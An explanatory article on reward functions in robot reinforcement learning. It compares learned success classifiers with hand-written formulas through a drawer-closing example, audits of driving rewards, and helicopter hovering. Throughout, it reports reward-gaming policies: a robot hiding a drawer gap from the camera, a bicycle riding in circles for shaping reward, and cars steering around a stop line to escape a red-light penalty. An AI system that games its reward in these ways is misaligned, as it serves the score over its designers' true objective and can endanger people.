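# Learned Classifier Rewards and Hand-Written Reward Functions in Robot Reinforcement Learning

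## What a reward function does and where it can come from

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, usually called the *policy*, by trial and error. In robotics, the policy might drive a car, fly a drone or move an arm. At each time step it receives an *observation*, such as a camera image or a set of joint angles, and outputs an *action*, such as a steering angle or a motor command. The action changes the world, and the cycle repeats with a new observation until the attempt ends. A recording of one attempt is called a *rollout*. After each step, a *reward function* computes a number, the *reward*, that scores what just happened. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that later rollouts have a higher total reward.

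What the algorithm tries to raise is the total over a whole rollout. That total is the *return*, and it usually gives less weight to rewards that come late. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an introduction to the field, gives the standard discounted form, which written out is:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward received ten steps from now counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no fixed end, and it makes a quick success worth more than a slow one. Since chance affects both the policy and the world, the goal is the highest *expected* return, which is the average return over all the rollouts the policy might produce.

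Algorithms differ in how they increase the return. A common method is to run the policy many times, find the actions that came before better-than-average returns, and make those actions more probable. The engineer's wishes affect this calculation only through the reward. If an engineer wants a robot to close a drawer and writes "minus the width of the gap" as the reward, whether the glasses in the drawer survive has no effect on the return, and so no effect on the policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) argues that even a perfect optimizer is only as good as the metric it optimizes. A better optimizer can even make things worse, since a weak one may never find the behavior that the reward scores too highly.

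### The reward and the true objective

The *true objective* is what the people involved want from the robot, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward stands in for this objective during training. The objective can be hard even to state, as in driving, where passengers, pedestrians and regulators all have a stake.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods for revising rewards by trial and error, distinguishes the objective from the reward using the example of a robot lifting a cube. The objective is to pick up the cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. The reward is a sum of three terms, one each for reaching, lifting and holding. The score measures how well the trained policy meets the objective, so eight successful holds in ten attempts give 0.8. If A(R) is the policy that results from training on reward R, and F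 gives a policy's score, the engineer's problem is to find the R that makes F(A(R)) as large as possible on average. R does not have to resemble F. A reward is judged by the policy it produces, and a high return under R is at best indirect evidence of a high score.

*Reward exploitation*, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, happens when a policy gets high reward in a way that does not serve the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that cleans a three-room house whose owner values each clean room at 1. If the reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic gets a reward of 1 and provides a value of 1, while a robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen gets no reward but provides a value of 2. Training that moves from the second policy to the first raises the reward and leaves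 the owner worse off. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no policy can get more reward than another while providing less value. Leaving something out of a reward is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell when just by inspecting the reward.

Skalse and colleagues generalize the example by calling two reward functions *hackable* if there is some pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders. If policies may choose actions at random, a stand-in reward avoids this only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this standard is far too restrictive. The objection seems right, since practically every reward that has trained a useful robot would fail it. Engineers need to know whether training will actually reach the bad policy, and it often does. Skalse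 and colleagues cite experiments with deliberately flawed rewards in which exploitation appeared in five of nine settings. They also report that the reward and the true objective typically rise together at first, then the true objective suddenly collapses while the reward keeps climbing, so early progress offers little reassurance.

Simple-looking reward formulas can also be exploited. HumanoidBench, a suite of simulated tasks for human-shaped robots, has hand-written rewards for walking and crawling. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, scripted policies can collect at least 75% of the available reward by hopping while facing backward or rocking in place.

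### Sparse and dense rewards

A *sparse* reward comes only at success or failure, for example 1 when the drawer shuts and 0 otherwise. A *dense* reward comes at every step. Sparse rewards tend to be close to the true objective but hard to learn from. If an untrained policy never shuts the drawer, every rollout scores 0, and the algorithm can't tell better rollouts from worse ones. A dense reward lets the algorithm compare rollouts from the first attempt, but its scores for intermediate steps depend on someone's guess about how the task should go. A *shaping reward* is a term that an engineer adds only to speed up learning, not because what it measures is a desired outcome.

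Despite the difficulty of learning from sparse rewards, many recent robotics projects use only a sparse outcome reward, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026). There is some evidence that denser rewards help, though. In *RoboReward* (2026), policies trained on three manipulation tasks with learned estimates of progress did nearly as well as those trained with the ground-truth reward, while those trained with a learned yes-or-no verdict did significantly worse.

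### Two sources of reward

A *hand-written reward* is a formula that a person chose to compute the reward from measured quantities such as speed or distance. Language models now write such formulas too, as program code. In a simulator, the program already holds the exact position of every object, so a formula can directly use how far a drawer is open. A real robot with only cameras must estimate that distance from pixels, which is a separate perception problem.

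*How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), a review of several robot-learning projects, describes how engineers have obtained the measurements a reward function needs. One team fixed an inertial sensor to a door to read the angle of the door and its handle. Another used a motion-capture system to measure how fast a four-legged robot walked. A grasping project compared images with and without the grasp and checked how far the gripper had closed. These solutions work, but each is specific to one task, and *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls many of them manual and tedious. They are barely possible for some materials. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) points out that measuring the full state of a rope or a cloth would require sensors on every part of it, and food is even harder to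 measure.

A *learned reward* replaces the formula with a model trained on examples, demonstrations or judgments. The case for it is that people often find it easier to say whether an outcome is a success than to write a program that checks, as Singh, Yang and colleagues observed in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019). For example, a person can easily tell from a photograph whether a cloth is draped over a box.

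Learned rewards come in four main kinds. A *success classifier* estimates from images or sensor readings whether the robot has completed the task. A *discriminator* is a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's behavior from demonstrated behavior, and it gives high reward when the policy's behavior resembles the demonstrations. A *preference reward model* scores rollouts to match people's choices between pairs of them. A *pretrained progress model*, trained on data from many tasks, estimates from video and a task description how far the task has advanced. The outputs may all be single numbers, but they measure different things. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, sorts the field by what the output measures: whether the task is done, how far along it is, or which of two attempts is better.

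All four kinds need data, and all can err on situations unlike that data. Training a policy makes this problem worse. A classifier with 99% accuracy on a fixed set of photographs may still give high scores to a few odd scenes, and a policy in training drifts toward those scenes because they earn high rewards. Singh and colleagues describe policies that reach states unlike any in the training set, which are then wrongly classified as successes. A failure that the reward scores as a success is a *false positive*. Larger models still have this problem. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, examined three state-of-the-art reward models and found that all of them gave too much reward to unsafe, clumsy or only superficially successful behavior. They attribute this to training data that consist mostly of successes.

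Formulas and learned models thus go wrong in different ways. An engineer can see from reading a formula that it has no term for broken glass, but no one can tell from a neural network's weights that it misjudges drawers in poor light.

### A worked example: closing a drawer

Take a robot arm that must push a drawer shut without breaking the glasses inside. (The numbers here are invented for illustration.) The drawer starts 20 cm open, and each rollout lasts five steps. The distance formula is minus the gap divided by 20 cm, so it runs from −1 (fully open) to 0 (shut). The success classifier looks at a camera image and outputs the probability that the drawer is shut, which serves directly as the reward. The discount factor is 0.9. A careful push might go like this:

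| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after the step (cm) | 16 | 11 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Discount weight | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Reward from the distance formula | −0.80 | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Reward from the classifier | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

Each return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its weight. The distance formula gives −0.80 − 0.495 − 0.243 − 0.073 − 0 = −1.61, and the classifier gives 0.01 + 0.018 + 0.041 + 0.292 + 0.623 = 0.98. The formula's reward changes with every centimeter. More than nine tenths of the classifier's total comes from the last two steps, so in practice it behaves almost like a sparse reward.

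The two rewards use unrelated scales, so their values do not show that the classifier scored the push more highly. Training depends on how a reward ranks different rollouts, so two more are needed for comparison. In the first, the arm pushes the drawer halfway and stops where it hides the remaining gap from the camera. The gaps are 16, 12, 10, 10 and 10 cm. The classifier outputs 0.01 and 0.02, then 0.90 three times once the gap is hidden. In the second, the arm slams the drawer shut in the first step and breaks the glasses. The gap is zero at all five steps, and the classifier outputs 0.95 each time.

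| Rollout | Return from the distance formula | Return from the classifier | Drawer shut, glasses whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful push | −1.61 | 0.98 | yes |
| Arm hides the gap | −2.44 | 2.00 | no |
| Slam | 0 | 3.89 | no |

The hidden gap is a false positive, and under the classifier it scores twice as high as the careful push. Skalse and colleagues list a very similar real case, in which a robot placed itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, and the reward model wrongly rewarded it. The formula handles the hidden gap correctly because it measures the gap directly. But both rewards rank the slam highest, because discounting favors speed and neither reward takes the glasses into account.

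### How to compare the two

A comparison of hand-written and learned rewards has to cover at least three things. *Human effort* includes the hours spent writing and tuning a formula or installing its sensors, as well as those spent on labels, demonstrations or comparisons. *Reliability under optimization* is how well a reward continues to match the true objective as the policy changes to increase that reward. *Policy quality* is how well the finished policy serves the true objective.

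Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a reward may improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully, and that an accurate estimator of progress may still be unsuitable for control. How reliable a reward must be depends on its use. Liang and colleagues observe that picking the best of several recorded rollouts requires only that the reward rank them correctly. Training a policy against the reward is the most demanding use, because training pushes the policy toward behavior that the reward wrongly scores highly.

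Comparing returns cannot settle any of this. In the drawer example, the formula and the classifier would both give the slam the highest return of any available rollout. A policy also has an unfair advantage when it is evaluated with the same reward it was trained on. The evaluation has to use something else, such as a direct check on the drawer and the glasses.

Without such a check, an increase in one kind of failure can go unnoticed, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using as reward the output of Robometer, a pretrained model that scores video against an instruction. They judged the results from the simulator's record of joints and contacts, which Robometer never receives. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training raised Robometer's average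 score and increased success by 10.2 percentage points, but it also increased wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, which neither the reward nor the success rate would have revealed. Training from the same starting policy, with the same algorithm and budget, on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same. On a physical arm, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on Robometer's score in 24.2%, and those trained on task completion in 10.0%.

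Matching the starting policy, algorithm and budget also matters when comparing rewards. Liang and colleagues warn that a policy's performance depends on the reward, the learning algorithm and the control system, so a difference between two policies is weak evidence about their rewards unless the rest is equal.

Human raters are good independent judges for many tasks, but video does not show everything. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two raters watched recordings and judged whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark's scores on tabletop manipulation (0.78) but poorly on assistive care (0.36). One care task was to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm. A policy that scored well on the hand-written reward at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. A judge would need a force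 reading to catch that reliably.

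## Writing a reward by hand for driving

To write a driving reward, an engineer lists the outcomes that matter, finds a way to measure each one, and combines the measurements into a single number, usually a weighted sum. Knox and colleagues give a starting list: progress to the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on people outside the car.

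Published reward functions for driving are usually short. One, for a car crossing an intersection where it can't see all the traffic, has three terms: −0.01 for every 0.2-second time step, −10 for a collision, and +1 for reaching the other side. The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that much of this research uses, has five. It adds 1 per meter of progress and 0.05 per km/h of added speed, and it subtracts for collision damage, overlap with the sidewalk, and overlap with the wrong lane.

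A simulator makes measurement easy, but someone still has to decide what to measure. The obvious measure of progress is the fraction of the route covered in each step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. Knox and colleagues point out that a car that always stops halfway then scores the same, on average, as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, though most passengers would much prefer the second car. Obeying the law is even harder to score, because the penalties include fines, lost time and sometimes jail, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. For comfort, a formula can penalize hard acceleration, but passengers are still frightened when a car brakes safely but a little later than a person would.

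The designer then has to choose weights that put meters, injuries and fright on one scale. Knox and colleagues suggest using money. Governments already price small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving reward built this way. In practice, researchers mostly adjust the weights by trial and error until the car drives acceptably.

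### Four difficulties and eight checks

Knox and colleagues see four difficulties in designing a driving reward. First, designers must measure and combine many attributes. Second, driving affects many stakeholders, and the right balance among them may differ by region, even for the same car. Third, there is no accepted method for showing that one reward is better than another, so researchers tend to train a policy, watch it drive, and guess which term caused the behavior they dislike. Fourth, much of the value of a trip comes at its end, which tempts designers to add shaping rewards for things like staying in the middle of the lane.

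Shaping belongs on this list because it can lead a policy to give up something people want for something no one wants for its own sake, such as accepting more collisions to stay centered in its lane. Every weighted sum trades some terms against others, but a trade between two things people care about, such as burning more fuel to avoid a collision, is a good one if the weights are right.

To make up for the missing evaluation method, Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks, most of which an engineer can apply without training anything. A reward that fails any of the first five has a problem, while failing one of the last three is only a warning. They applied the checks to 19 publications about reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten of these in more depth, writing to the authors for details missing from the papers.

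| Check | What to look for | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that pay for a way of driving, not for an outcome | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping, 2 arguably |
| Preference orderings | Pairs of trips that the reward ranks differently from people | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | A crash rate at which driving still pays, but which people would not accept | 9 of 9 too lenient |
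| Learnable loopholes | Bad habits in trained policies that raise the return | No catastrophic case, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term | All 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until the policy looks good | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, time step or ending conditions | 9 of 10 |

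The shaping terms in the 13 papers included penalties for changing lanes and for not steering straight, and rewards for overtaking. Each of these can discourage good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 papers were among the ten studied closely. None of the eight separated its shaping terms from its true reward, and only one discussed the harm they might do. That paper, on a racing game, reported the mild loophole in the table, in which the car did not take the fastest line around the track because the reward kept it near the center.

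The preference check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Under CARLA's 2017 reward, on a 1 km route, the car that crashes earns 500 for distance and 3 for speed and loses 2 for leaving the lane, for a total of 501. The parked car earns 0. In Knox and colleagues' reconstruction of the formula, even total damage to the car subtracts only 0.00002, so the policy loses almost nothing by crashing except the reward for the 500 meters it didn't drive.

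This flaw is serious, but a car trained on such a reward won't necessarily crash on purpose, because a completed trip earns 1,003, twice as much as the crash. The wrong ordering does harm when the policy can't yet finish the trip safely, or when the safer maneuver makes less progress. One of the seven failing rewards was for the racing game, where real-world safety standards hardly apply.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards other than these checks, but it judged the checks difficult to carry out. In particular, no one can go through every traffic situation by hand to see whether a reward encourages bad behavior.

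### How many crashes a reward allows

The risk-tolerance check is worth working through, because it turns a list of weights into a crash rate. It uses three outcomes: a completed trip, a crash halfway, and staying parked. Let p be the share of trips that succeed. Driving and staying parked are equally good under the reward when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. Solving for p gives the *indifference point*:

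p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

As an invented example, suppose a completed trip earns +100, a crash −100 and staying parked 0. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return when the probability of a crash is p = 100/200 = 0.5, so a car that crashes on 49% of its trips gets a higher expected return than one that stays parked. The weights look balanced, and an engineer could choose them without noticing this.

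The three-term intersection reward is one of the two that passed the preference check. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and earns 0.8, a crash halfway earns −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second time limit earns −1. Trying to cross and waiting therefore have the same expected reward when the probability of success is p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835, or about five successes per crash. To convert this into distance, they take the number of successful trips per crash, p/(1 − p), add the half trip that ended in the crash, and multiply by the trip length of about 20 meters. The result is a break-even point of one crash per 0.11 km.

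The strictest reward in the audit, for driving through crowds, penalizes a crash by 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in meters per second. Under this reward, driving scores the same as staying parked if the car crashes once every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often per kilometer. Under the seven rewards that rank a crash above staying parked, driving scores higher than staying parked no matter how often the car crashes. (The paper's appendix gives the return for the crash under the strictest reward as −515.71, which leaves out the speed term. The correct value is about −2,342, which agrees with the paper's final figures.)

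These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and they ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers use in training. Discounting can make a reward even more lenient. At a typical γ of 0.99 and a time step of 0.1 seconds, a crash one minute away counts for only about 0.24% of its full penalty. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but better assumptions about route length would not close a gap of three orders of magnitude.

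An engineer can also start from an acceptable crash rate and calculate the penalty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 10 km trip earns a reward of 10,000 and that the limit is one crash per million kilometers. A million kilometers is 100,000 trips, which earn a total of one billion. The penalty for a crash must then be about one billion for the net reward of driving to fall to zero at that crash rate.

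A penalty that size makes learning very difficult. A policy that already crashes only once in 1,000 trips would have an average return of about 9,990 − 1,000,000, or −990,000 per trip, while a parked car gets 0. Training would therefore teach the policy not to drive, and a policy that doesn't drive gathers no experience from which to improve. Even a policy right at the limit is hard to train. About nine in ten batches of 10,000 trips would contain no crash, and so no direct evidence of what causes one. In the remaining batches, the crash penalty would be 100,000 times larger than any other number and would dominate the update. Dividing all the rewards by a billion does not help, because the ratio between them stays the same.

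Knox and colleagues agree that this is a real obstacle, but they don't think it justifies a lenient reward. An engineer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. The small penalty is then temporary shaping, and by the end of training the policy is optimizing the intended reward.

### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

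There is one kind of shaping that is provably harmless in an important sense. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer starts with a *potential* Φ (phi), a function that assigns a number to every state of the world. For a car, Φ might be minus the distance still to drive. When the car moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

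F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor as in the return. Over a rollout of n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate term in this telescoping sum appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last terms remain. If the potential is zero in every state that ends a rollout, the sum equals −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the car started. The returns of all rollouts from the same start therefore shift by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

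The requirement that Φ be zero at final states is easy to overlook. Suppose Φ is minus the remaining distance and the engineer doesn't set it to zero when a crash ends the rollout. The leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is then larger the closer the crash was to the destination, so the shaping rewards progress made before crashing.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make the best policy worse in some task unless the engineer knows more about how that task works. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

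*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a well-known case of shaping that went wrong. The task was to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the policy for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed toward the goal.

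Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, illustrates the problem with a row of states. Every move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns +100. If the engineer adds 3 for each move toward the goal, a move forward earns +2 and a move back still earns −1, so going forward and back earns +1. Without discounting, an agent that does this forever earns more than one that goes to the goal. With a potential that rises by 3 with each state, a move forward also earns +2, but a move back earns −4. The round trip then earns −2, the same as before the shaping, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth.

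The same contrast applies to lane centering. A hypothetical penalty might subtract 0.1 per step for each meter between the car and the center of its lane. At ten steps per second, a car that moves 2 meters off center for 3 seconds to pass a stopped van loses 6. If the engineer instead uses −0.1 times the offset as a potential, with no discounting, the car loses 0.2 when it moves out and regains 0.2 when it returns. The policy still gets feedback about where to drive, but passing the van adds no net penalty.

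A reward term based on changes in a quantity is suitable only for hints. CARLA's 2017 reward penalizes changes in how much of the car overlaps the sidewalk, so a car that drives onto the sidewalk loses 2 and gets the 2 back when it leaves. Without discounting, driving along the sidewalk for a whole block is penalized no more than touching it with all four wheels for an instant. Staying off the sidewalk is an outcome people want, so its term has to penalize the car for as long as it is there.

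The theorem also doesn't cover how fast a policy learns, which depends on Φ. The ideal Φ is the return that the best policy would get from each state, which the engineer doesn't know. Ng, Harada and Russell report much shorter training times with rough estimates based on distance or completed subgoals. However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, observes that most successful robot learning has used simpler shaping terms without this guarantee. A term that changes the best policy in theory may do little harm if training would never have found that policy anyway. Still, the guarantee takes little effort to get, and it rules out one possible cause when a car behaves strangely.

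### Simple rewards at a large scale

Two projects from 2025 are evidence against being too pessimistic about hand-written rewards. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) replaced a popular shaped reward with a much simpler one. The earlier reward, from a planner called Roach, adds up terms for matching a desired speed, position and heading computed by hand-written driving rules. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green for a short time, so some policies learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one.

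Jaeger and colleagues' reward at each step is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step. Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a particular soft rule, such as the speed limit, and smaller while the car breaks it. A major infraction, such as a collision, ends the rollout. T is an additional penalty of 1 for collisions and red-light violations, and 0 otherwise. The total reward for a route is at most 100, so a policy can't accumulate reward by waiting or circling.

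The simple reward did not outperform the other one under the usual training settings. Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards at two mini-batch sizes (the number of recorded steps used in each policy update). They measured performance with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction.

| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
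|---|---|---|
| Roach, shaped | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL, simple | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger batches, the policy trained on Roach's reward got stuck not driving on many routes. Roach's reward gives a stopped car credit for good position and heading, which the simple reward does not. Large batches matter because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues then trained with 300 million samples in CARLA, which took a week on one machine with eight GPUs, and reached a driving score of 64. Their reproduction of the original Roach scored 22, and a rule-based planner that reads details of upcoming scenarios from the simulator scored 73.

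The reward accounts for only a small part of the 42-point gain over Roach. Better training settings alone raised Roach's score from 22 to 33. With each reward at its better batch size, the simple one was ahead by 4 points. The largest gain, from 31 to 64, came from more data and still larger batches. The simple reward's main advantage seems to be that it keeps working at a scale where the shaped one breaks down.

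With small changes, the method also worked in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded real traffic. After 500 million samples it scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other cars replayed their recorded paths and 90.6 when they reacted. The best rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1.

The other project is Apple's GIGAFLOW. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy by *self-play*, in which the same network controls every moving road user in the simulation. They rewarded the policy for reaching goals and for driving centered in and aligned with the lane, and penalized it for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and excessive acceleration and jerk (sudden changes in acceleration). The reward is simple, but its lane terms are shaping by Knox and colleagues' definition.

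Each simulated driver gets random reward weights, which the policy receives as an input. One network therefore learns a range of driving styles. Some drivers are cautious, and a few will drive against the traffic. An engineer still has to choose the weights that produce the best driving, but can do so after training by watching the results, without retraining for each attempt.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one eight-GPU machine. The policy trained without human driving data and without the benchmarks, and it beat the previous best results on all three benchmarks that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic and 99.16 on Waymax, another simulator built from recorded traffic, and it averaged 94.7 on CARLA's older and easier routes. In long simulations where every driver had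 cautious weights, cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents.

Jaeger and colleagues object that this recipe uses an enormous amount of data. Their own best model scored 93.1 on the same nuPlan test with one billion samples, against GIGAFLOW's one trillion. They suspect that GIGAFLOW needs more data partly because it learns many driving styles at once. However, its simulator is so much faster that the total compute was similar. They also note that in the Waymax test the policy's route information reveals which lane the human driver used, so that score may be inflated.

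CaRL's reward fails Knox and colleagues' preference check, as did seven of the nine rewards in the audit. It gives 50 − 1 = 49 for a crash halfway along the route and 0 for staying parked. The best reinforcement-learning planner in Jaeger and colleagues' CARLA comparison was trained on this reward.

The check is valid but narrower than it first appears. A policy that can finish the route loses 51 points by crashing halfway, which is enough reason to avoid the crash. The size of the penalty matters when driving safely slows progress, for example when the car could save time by pulling into a tight gap. It also matters when someone uses the reward to decide whether the car is good enough to drive at all, since a car that crashes on every trip would pass under CaRL's reward.

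### What the simulator scores leave out

A benchmark score is also a hand-written formula, and it can have the same gaps as a reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that CARLA penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's score does not account for red lights at all. So a high nuPlan score is not evidence that a car stops at red lights.

The figure of 3 million km between incidents comes from a simulation in which every other driver was a cautious copy of the same policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for comparison that American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but real traffic includes people who drive differently from that policy, and real cars don't receive the exact positions and speeds of everything nearby. Jaeger and colleagues also gave their planner perfect perception, and they warn that their limits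 on acceleration may be too loose for comfort in a real car. Neither group tested its policy on a real road.

The most informative follow-up so far is *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). It rebuilds GIGAFLOW's approach on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers want to put such a policy in a real car. The reward function gives 0.25 for each waypoint the car reaches. A collision subtracts C × (1 + 0.1v), where C is a random weight between 0 and 1 and v is the speed in meters per second. At the highest weight and 10 m/s, a crash subtracts 2, which cancels the reward from eight waypoints. The same formula applies to hitting the edge of the road, with a separately drawn C. Smaller terms cover red lights, comfort, lane position and speed.

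On CARLA's older test routes, their two policies had driving scores of 30 and 29, against GIGAFLOW's 93. The reward can't explain the whole gap, since their networks were a tenth of the size, were trained on far less driving, and were not trained on CARLA's maps. The individual failures are better evidence about the reward than the total scores are.

Running red lights was a common failure. The reward penalizes the car for crossing a stop line while the light is red, but the line covers only the lane entering the intersection. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations by one policy. In about 16% of them, the car had swung into the oncoming lane and gone around the line. Most of the others happened because CARLA and the training simulator define the violation differently. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, GIGAFLOW's red-light term was very similar, yet its policy hardly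 ever ran a red light. Apparently, policies trained with the same loophole can differ in whether they exploit it, so it is hard to rule out loopholes in a reward by watching a single policy.

Other failures occurred because the reward has no term for stopping at stop lines or letting pedestrians cross. In 63 test scenes where a car on a side road met one on a main road, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed which car yielded in only one scene. The car stopped 39% of the time when a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, and gave way 85% of the time when the pedestrian was already walking, usually by passing behind them. An engineer could have predicted trouble here from the missing-attributes check alone, before starting training that took more than a week.

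The exact size of the weights, however, mattered less than the effort spent on tuning them might suggest. Cars with a very low penalty for hitting the road edge hit it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 (out of a maximum of 1) made no visible difference. Collisions followed a similar pattern, and 49% of them involved at least one driver whose collision weight was below 0.1. This fits the explanation for CaRL's success that once the penalty for a crash clearly exceeds the reward gained by crashing, a capable policy avoids it, and a larger penalty adds little. These crashes were simulated, and their rates were still far too high for real roads, so the finding does not show that a small penalty is enough to reach one crash per million kilometers.

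Other recent work changes the setting more than the reward formula. Like GIGAFLOW, *TerraZero* (2026) uses self-play without demonstrations, but it generates its driving environments procedurally instead of using a fixed set of synthetic maps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that earlier self-play work on driving all used lists of objects as input, and it trains a policy on camera views instead. To make this feasible, it replaces reinforcement learning with a form of imitation.

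Several groups have concluded that a hand-written reward needs to be supplemented with human data. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximize reward may behave unpredictably and coordinate badly with people, and it adds a reward for human-like driving based on a model of human drivers. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, found that adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play on 100 training maps cut at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8% of test scenes. Increasing the number of maps to 50,000 reduced the rate more, to 3.8%, without any human data.

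Some driving rules are hard to write as a formula at all. Sisask and colleagues can easily add a penalty for being inside an intersection while the light is red, which would close the loophole involving the oncoming lane. But they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded at a stop line, and they suggest learning that behavior from human driving instead.

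## Writing a reward by hand for flying

Aircraft are harder to control than cars, but their rewards are often easier to write. It is hard to write a formula for yielding at a stop line because yielding depends on what several people are doing and what they expect of each other. Many flying tasks, by contrast, have a numerical goal, such as a position to hold or a lap time to beat. The engineer still has to turn that number into a reward a policy can learn from and add whatever terms a real aircraft needs.

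### Hovering as a squared error

Ng, Kim and colleagues, in *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2003), trained a policy to fly a 3.6-meter Yamaha helicopter. They recorded a human pilot for several minutes, fitted a simulator to the recording and trained the policy there. The task was to hover at a chosen point, facing a chosen direction. The reward at each step is minus a weighted sum of squares:

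R = −[a(x − x₀)² + b(y − y₀)² + c(z − z₀)² + d·u² + e·v² + f·w² + g(ω − ω₀)²]

Here x, y and z are the helicopter's position; u, v and w are its speeds in the three directions; and ω is its heading. The subscript 0 marks the target. A second sum of squares penalizes large control inputs.

Ng and colleagues chose the weights a to g by hand so that all the terms had roughly the same order of magnitude. A rule that crude would be reckless for driving, but it works for hovering because being motionless at the target is best on all seven terms. That state gets the highest possible score, zero, with any positive weights, so the weights affect only how the helicopter gets there.

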